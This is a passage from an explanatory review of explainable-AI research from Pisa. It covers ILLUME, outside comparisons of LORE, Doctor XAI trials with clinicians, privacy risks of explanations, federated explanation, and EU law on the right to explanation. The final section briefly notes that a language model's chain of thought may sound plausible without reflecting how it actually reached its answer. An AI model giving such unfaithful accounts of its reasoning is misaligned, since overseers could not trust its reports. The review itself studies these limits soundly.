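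In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), which Monreale did not co-author, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues criticised local methods, including LORE, for being slow, unstable and sensitive to their settings. They attributed these problems mainly to the artificial neighbours. Their method, ILLUME, trains once and can then explain any case, whereas local methods must train a new model for every explanation.

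It does this with a neural network that produces a separate grid of weights, $W(x)$, for each person $x$. The weights turn her original features into a few new ones, $z = W(x)x$. A single readable model then learns to imitate the black box for everyone, using the new features. Since each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, ILLUME can translate the result back into terms such as income and age. If the readable model gives new feature $r$ the weight $\beta_r$, then the importance of original feature $j$ for this person is

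$$\psi_j(x) = \sum_r \beta_r W_{j,r}(x)$$

The $\beta_r$ are the same for everyone, but the $W_{j,r}$ are specific to her. ILLUME produces rules instead when the readable model is a decision tree.

Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on artificial black boxes whose true logic they knew. They compared it with LIME and SHAP, another popular method, which gives each feature a share of the prediction. They scored each method's feature weights by their similarity to the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.588, LIME 0.420 and SHAP 0.303. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, the scores fell to 0.077, 0.054 and 0.030, so none of the three recovered much of the true logic. The score for ILLUME's rules, on a similar scale, also fell, from 0.531 to 0.166.

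ILLUME has another weakness. When its readable model disagrees with the black box, it finds the most similar case with the same decision on which the two agree, and gives the person that case's explanation. The authors call this "perfect fidelity". In the tests with artificial black boxes, the tree was right only 70 to 74% of the time, so more than a quarter of people would have received someone else's explanation. The reasons for decisions about similar people may well be similar, as H3 assumes, but an applicant should at least know that her explanation comes from another person's case.

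### Tests by other researchers

The results so far come from the lab itself. Two groups outside Pisa have compared LORE with their own methods, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

In *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan credited LORE as the first method they knew of to combine factual and counterfactual rules. Their own method, T-CREx, trains one tree on real data and the black box's decisions, then looks up the best counterfactual rule for each person. They compared it with LORE and two other methods on nine datasets, measuring a rule's accuracy by how many of the real people who met it got the desired outcome. The stricter of two versions of T-CREx was the most accurate on eight datasets, and a method called AReS was the most accurate on the ninth. T-CREx needed less than five seconds to explain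 every test case in all nine datasets and was orders of magnitude faster than the older methods.

Bewley and colleagues also found a flaw in XAI-Lib, the lab's public code library. The code splits a category such as marital status into several yes-or-no columns and treats each one as an ordinary number, so it can produce a rule that requires a person to be both married and divorced. The 2018 version of LORE used a tree program that handles categories directly, so the flaw is probably in the later code and not in the method, but it still affects anyone who uses the library. The J.P. Morgan researchers repaired such rules by choosing one of the categories at random, which may have lowered LORE's accuracy in their comparison. Unlike LOREsa, T-CREx cannot rule out impossible changes, so it may advise someone to become younger.

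Bobek and Nalepa (2023), at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, ran a broader test in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, comparing their method, LUX, with LORE, Anchor and EXPLAN on 57 real datasets. They appear to have reported average ranks, from 1 for the worst method to 4 for the best. On fidelity, LORE (2.54) ranked above Anchor (1.58) but below LUX (3.40). LORE's rules were the least simple of the four methods', at 1.57.

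The results on stability only partly agree with the lab's. LORE ranked well above Anchor on consistency, which here means giving the same explanation when the request is repeated. This matches the Pisa finding, but the table has identical figures for consistency and for agreement with SHAP, so one of the rows may be a mistake. On a separate measure of stability, Anchor ranked slightly higher, at 2.88 against 2.50.

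Bobek and Nalepa attributed some of LORE's problems to the artificial neighbours it generates. Some branches of its trees, which they call "phantom branches", contain only artificial cases. A counterfactual rule from such a branch may require an applicant to become a kind of person who does not exist in the data. LUX avoids most of this by relying mainly on real cases, but it needs a dataset, which an outside auditor may not have. Neither group reported separate results for LOREsa, so the lab's claims for its improved version are still supported only by its own tests.

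## 2020 to 2026: clinicians, privacy and the courts

A rule can closely match a black box's predictions and still not help the person who reads it. The lab studied this problem in medicine, where the reader is usually a doctor or nurse who must decide how much to trust a model's prediction.

### Explaining predictions from patient records

LORE works on a table with a fixed set of features, but a patient's history is a sequence of visits, each with its own list of diagnosis codes. In *Doctor XAI* (2020), Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi adapted the lab's approach to such histories and used it to explain Doctor AI, a neural network built by other researchers that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from those at past visits.

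If a program treats diagnosis codes as unrelated labels, a broken hand is as different from a broken wrist as from food poisoning. Doctor XAI avoids this with a medical ontology, a tree that groups specific conditions under more general ones. If $L$ is the lowest category that contains both codes $c_1$ and $c_2$, $R$ is the root of the tree and $d$ counts the steps between two points, the similarity of the codes is

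$$\text{sim}(c_1,c_2) = \frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L)+d(c_2,L)+2\,d(L,R)}$$

Two codes directly below the same category have a similarity of 4/6, or about 0.67, if that category is two steps from the root. Codes that share only the root have a similarity of 0.

The method then works as follows:

1. Find the real patients whose histories are most similar to the patient's.
2. Create artificial patients by deleting a whole family of diagnoses from those histories, such as every disorder of fluid and acid-base balance.
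3. Ask Doctor AI for its predictions about the artificial patients.
4. Turn each history into a row of numbers. A diagnosis scores 0.5 if it occurred at the last visit, 0.25 if it occurred at the visit before, and so on, and these scores add up.
5. Train a decision tree on the rows and read off the rule that applies to the patient.

Deleting whole families keeps the artificial patients medically meaningful. A patient with seven codes from three families has 8 possible deletions instead of 128.

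The authors tested the method on 1,000 patients from a Boston hospital's database of intensive-care records. They measured fidelity with a score that penalises both missed and spurious diagnoses. When the method started from ten real neighbours, the trees' average fidelity was 0.89 with the ontology and 0.77 without it. With 50 neighbours, the advantage almost disappeared (0.79 against 0.78).

The black box, Doctor AI, predicted poorly. Its top ten predictions included 35% of the diagnoses at the next visit, while listing the most frequent earlier diagnoses caught 38%. Panigutti and colleagues said that predictive performance was not their goal, and they had trained Doctor AI on far less data than its creators had. Still, a clinician would have received fairly faithful explanations of a model that performed no better than that list.

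### How explanations changed health workers' estimates

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, including Pedreschi and Giannotti, tested Doctor XAI with health workers. Monreale was not an author of this study or of the original Doctor XAI paper.

The researchers recruited 31 people online and analysed the answers of 28: 20 nurses, five doctors and three others. Participants read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with only the prediction and once with an explanation as well, in random order. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and showed diagnoses missing from the history that would have changed it.

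The main measure was the weight of advice. If $I$ is the first estimate, $F$ the final one and $A$ the AI's advice, it is

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

The AI always predicted a heart attack, so $A$ was 100. A nurse who raised an estimate from 40% to 60% would have moved a third of the way to 100, for a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one ($p = 0.002$), so at least half of the participants ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation.

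Their stated trust in the system, their confidence and their intention to use it did not differ significantly between the two versions. Many were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier, but found that it put too much on the screen and took a long time to interpret. People relied more on the advice even though they thought little of the explanation, and the authors suggested that this might be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

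The study cannot show whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it was right, because the researchers chose only patients for whom it was right, so every move towards its advice was an improvement. If the explanations are equally persuasive when the AI is wrong, they would lead clinicians to make mistakes. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with some wrong predictions, which the researchers proposed as future work.

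The sample was also small, with only 28 health professionals. The final report on the lab's European grant, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, cites this paper for a validation with more than 200, a figure that may include other trials. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, a later paper by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, treated interface design as a separate problem from extracting the explanation, and one that researchers had neglected.

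### Explanations that expose training data

Monreale has continued to specialise in privacy. She teaches "Privacy in Big Data and AI" in a series of free online courses described in the University of Pisa's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. In the same series, Guidotti teaches explainable AI and Ruggieri teaches fairness.

Monreale's research connects explanation with privacy, because an explanation reveals something about a model, which can in turn reveal something about the people whose records trained it. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership alone would disclose the diagnosis.

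Naretto and Monreale (2022), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers*, reported that decision trees built to explain a whole model increase this risk. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, extended the work to local explanations. Their framework simulates attacks, first on the black box and then on its surrogate, and measures how often they succeed, much as PRUDEnce does for datasets.

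They used the *adult* income data, a file of 150,000 bank customers and an artificial dataset of 30,000 records. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, then explained each model with TREPAN, a 1990s method that builds one decision tree for the whole model. The table gives the results of the best-known attack, for an attacker who has data similar to the training data. Recall is the share of training records that the attack identifies, and precision is the share of the records it labels as training records that were in the training data.

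| Dataset and model | Recall, black box | Recall, surrogate | Precision, black box | Precision, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult*, random forest | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Adult*, neural network | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Bank, random forest | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bank, neural network | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Artificial, random forest | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
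| Artificial, neural network | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Recall rose in every case, most of all for the bank's neural network. The increase was even larger for some attackers with little prior knowledge. An attacker who knew only the number of features found 36% of the training records by attacking the *adult* random forest and 77% by attacking its surrogate.

These figures probably overstate the harm. Precision mostly stayed the same, and for the bank's neural network it fell, so the attacker found more members but was no surer about any one of them. Labelling more records as members would by itself raise recall. With two newer attacks that need only a model's decisions, the surrogate often added little risk, because the black box was already about as exposed.

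For local explanations, the authors used LORE and concluded that the exposure was no higher than for the black box. This was generally true, but in the best-known attack on the bank's neural network, for example, recall rose from 0.25 to 0.69. The risk was low when the attacker had few explanations, grew as the number increased and levelled off at about 80.

The difference between global and local explanations makes sense. TREPAN fits its tree to an enlarged version of the original training data and imitates the whole model. LORE trains each tree on invented cases and covers only a small part of the model's decision boundary, so an attacker would need many trees to reconstruct all of it. Giving one refused applicant one rule is therefore unlikely to endanger anyone's privacy. The lab's proposed watchdog platforms, where people would pool the decisions they received, would need more care if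 they also collected explanations.

### Explaining a model without collecting the data

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a model together without sharing their patients' records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated parameters to a central server, so the server has no data from which to build an explanation.

*GLOR-FLEX*, a 2024 paper by Haffar, Naretto, Monreale and colleagues, proposed a solution. Each participant builds a shallow TREPAN tree for its own model, turns every path into a rule, and sends the rules to the server with 1,000 artificial records that resemble its real ones. The server evaluates the rules on the artificial records and uses GLocalX, the lab's method for combining local explanations, to merge the rules.

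With the data spread evenly among four participants and rules filtered at the lowest setting Haffar and colleagues recommend, the merged rules matched the global model on 85% of cases for *adult*, 77% for a physical-activity dataset and 96% for an artificial dataset. A single tree that the server trained on the artificial records alone scored 64%, 69% and 88%. The merged explanation had 1,174 rules for *adult* and 4,223 for physical activity, compared with about 30 in the single trees. Haffar and colleagues intended it for machine-learning experts, but even experts would struggle to read thousands of rules.

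The privacy protection is also less certain than the design suggests. The participants do not share their trees because a tree could help an attacker, but a complete set of rules from a tree contains the same decision logic. The protection must therefore come mainly from keeping the trees shallow. The authors did not test the protection with simulated attacks and left the privacy risk of sharing explanations to future work.

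Monreale and her colleagues have since tried other methods. *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability*, by Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, uses differential privacy, an approach based on calibrated noise that had been avoided in PRUDEnce. *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations* (2026), also by Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, combines explanations from separate participants. They found that the results ranked features much as an explanation with access to all the data would. Both methods give feature weights rather than the logic rules preferred in the 2018 programme.

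### Two duties under one law

The GDPR requires a bank to give a refused applicant meaningful information about the logic of the decision. It also requires the bank to protect the personal data of earlier borrowers, whose records were used to train the model. A fuller explanation of the model may reveal more about those borrowers.

Research by others suggests that no single technique will remove this conflict. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 57 studies and reported attacks on many types of explanation, including some in commercial use. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies of attacks and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. The risk depends on what the explanation reveals, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker already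 knows and wants to learn.

Oksuz and colleagues also pointed out that once an organisation has released a global surrogate, it can no longer limit how often people query it. That is a reason to give applicants local explanations and show the global one only to a regulator or auditor. Local explanations still need protection, because they can reveal private facts about the person they concern to anyone else who obtains them.

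### The Court of Justice on credit scoring

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the applicant's side of this conflict on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She asked the agency under Article 15 of the GDPR for meaningful information about the logic involved.

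The Court held that the agency had to give her a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. It reasoned that a person who does not understand a decision cannot effectively use her rights under Article 22 to give her point of view and contest it.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over a complex algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either one.

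Companies cannot refuse just by claiming a trade secret. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. The same procedure could be used for an explanation that would expose people in the training data.

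The ruling supports the reading of the GDPR that the Pisa authors had relied on over that of Wachter and colleagues. The Court's suggestion about changed data also closely resembles LORE's counterfactual rules.

But "actually applied" is a demanding standard for any surrogate. The advice in LORE's counterfactual rules often failed in the lab's first tests. A bank that gave such advice without checking it against its own model could mislead the applicant about the procedure it had used. If the bank used a readable points system, it could meet the standard without a surrogate.

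### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to explanation in Article 86. A person may ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This wording is close to the phrase that the lab had mistakenly attributed to the GDPR. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part.

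The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be used for a high-risk purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, but systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

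In *AI Act, trasparenza ed explainable AI* (2025), Tramacere, Di Vece and colleagues, including Pedreschi and Giannotti but not Monreale, described Article 86 as a limited remedy, not a new right. They noted that it excludes medical systems, for example, so a patient could probably not use it to demand an explanation of the output of a system like Doctor AI.

The Act as adopted made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 but does not separately delay Article 86. The delayed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so it is debatable whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

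The delay also matters because, as Tramacere and colleagues argued, the right will be effective only if the company that built the system has already met its own duties on transparency and human oversight. A bank that bought a scoring system can hardly explain a decision if the developer did not document its choices.

### Explanation and lawfulness

In 2018 the Pisa authors presented the lack of technology as the main obstacle to the right to explanation. The 2025 article gives technology a smaller role. It distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, since knowing how an algorithm works does not show that its conclusions are lawful. For example, a rule might accurately state that a bank refused an applicant because of her neighbourhood, but the refusal could still be unlawful discrimination.

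Tramacere and colleagues argued that people can judge whether a decision is lawful only if they can check the whole life of the system: whether its purpose was legitimate, whether its developers followed the law, and whether the final decision is both explainable and lawful. Under explanation by design, developers were already meant to deliver an explanation with their model. Black box explanation reconstructs a model's logic from its decisions alone, so it cannot reveal the model's purpose or how its developers chose the data.

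The article also cites the AI Act's requirement that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. In the study of health workers, participants relied more on advice that came with an explanation, but did not report trusting it more, so adding an explanation may not be enough to meet this requirement.

### The limits for generative AI

Tramacere and colleagues thought existing methods gave a solid starting point for explaining models that choose among set options, such as granting or refusing a loan. They expected most high-risk applications to use such models. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, they wrote that researchers had not yet settled even what an explanation should be, and that existing methods would need to change.

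LORE's method is hard to apply to language models. It varies an applicant's features and checks whether the decision is still "refuse", but a request to a language model has no fixed list of features, and two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. Researchers would first have to decide which changes to the request to try and which answers to count as the same. The size of these models and the secrecy of their owners add to the difficulty.

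A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, known as a chain of thought. The authors warned that these reasons may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached the answer. Rudin raised a similar objection to surrogates. The authors also called for entirely new methods and described the use of generative AI in high-risk applications as a largely open problem.
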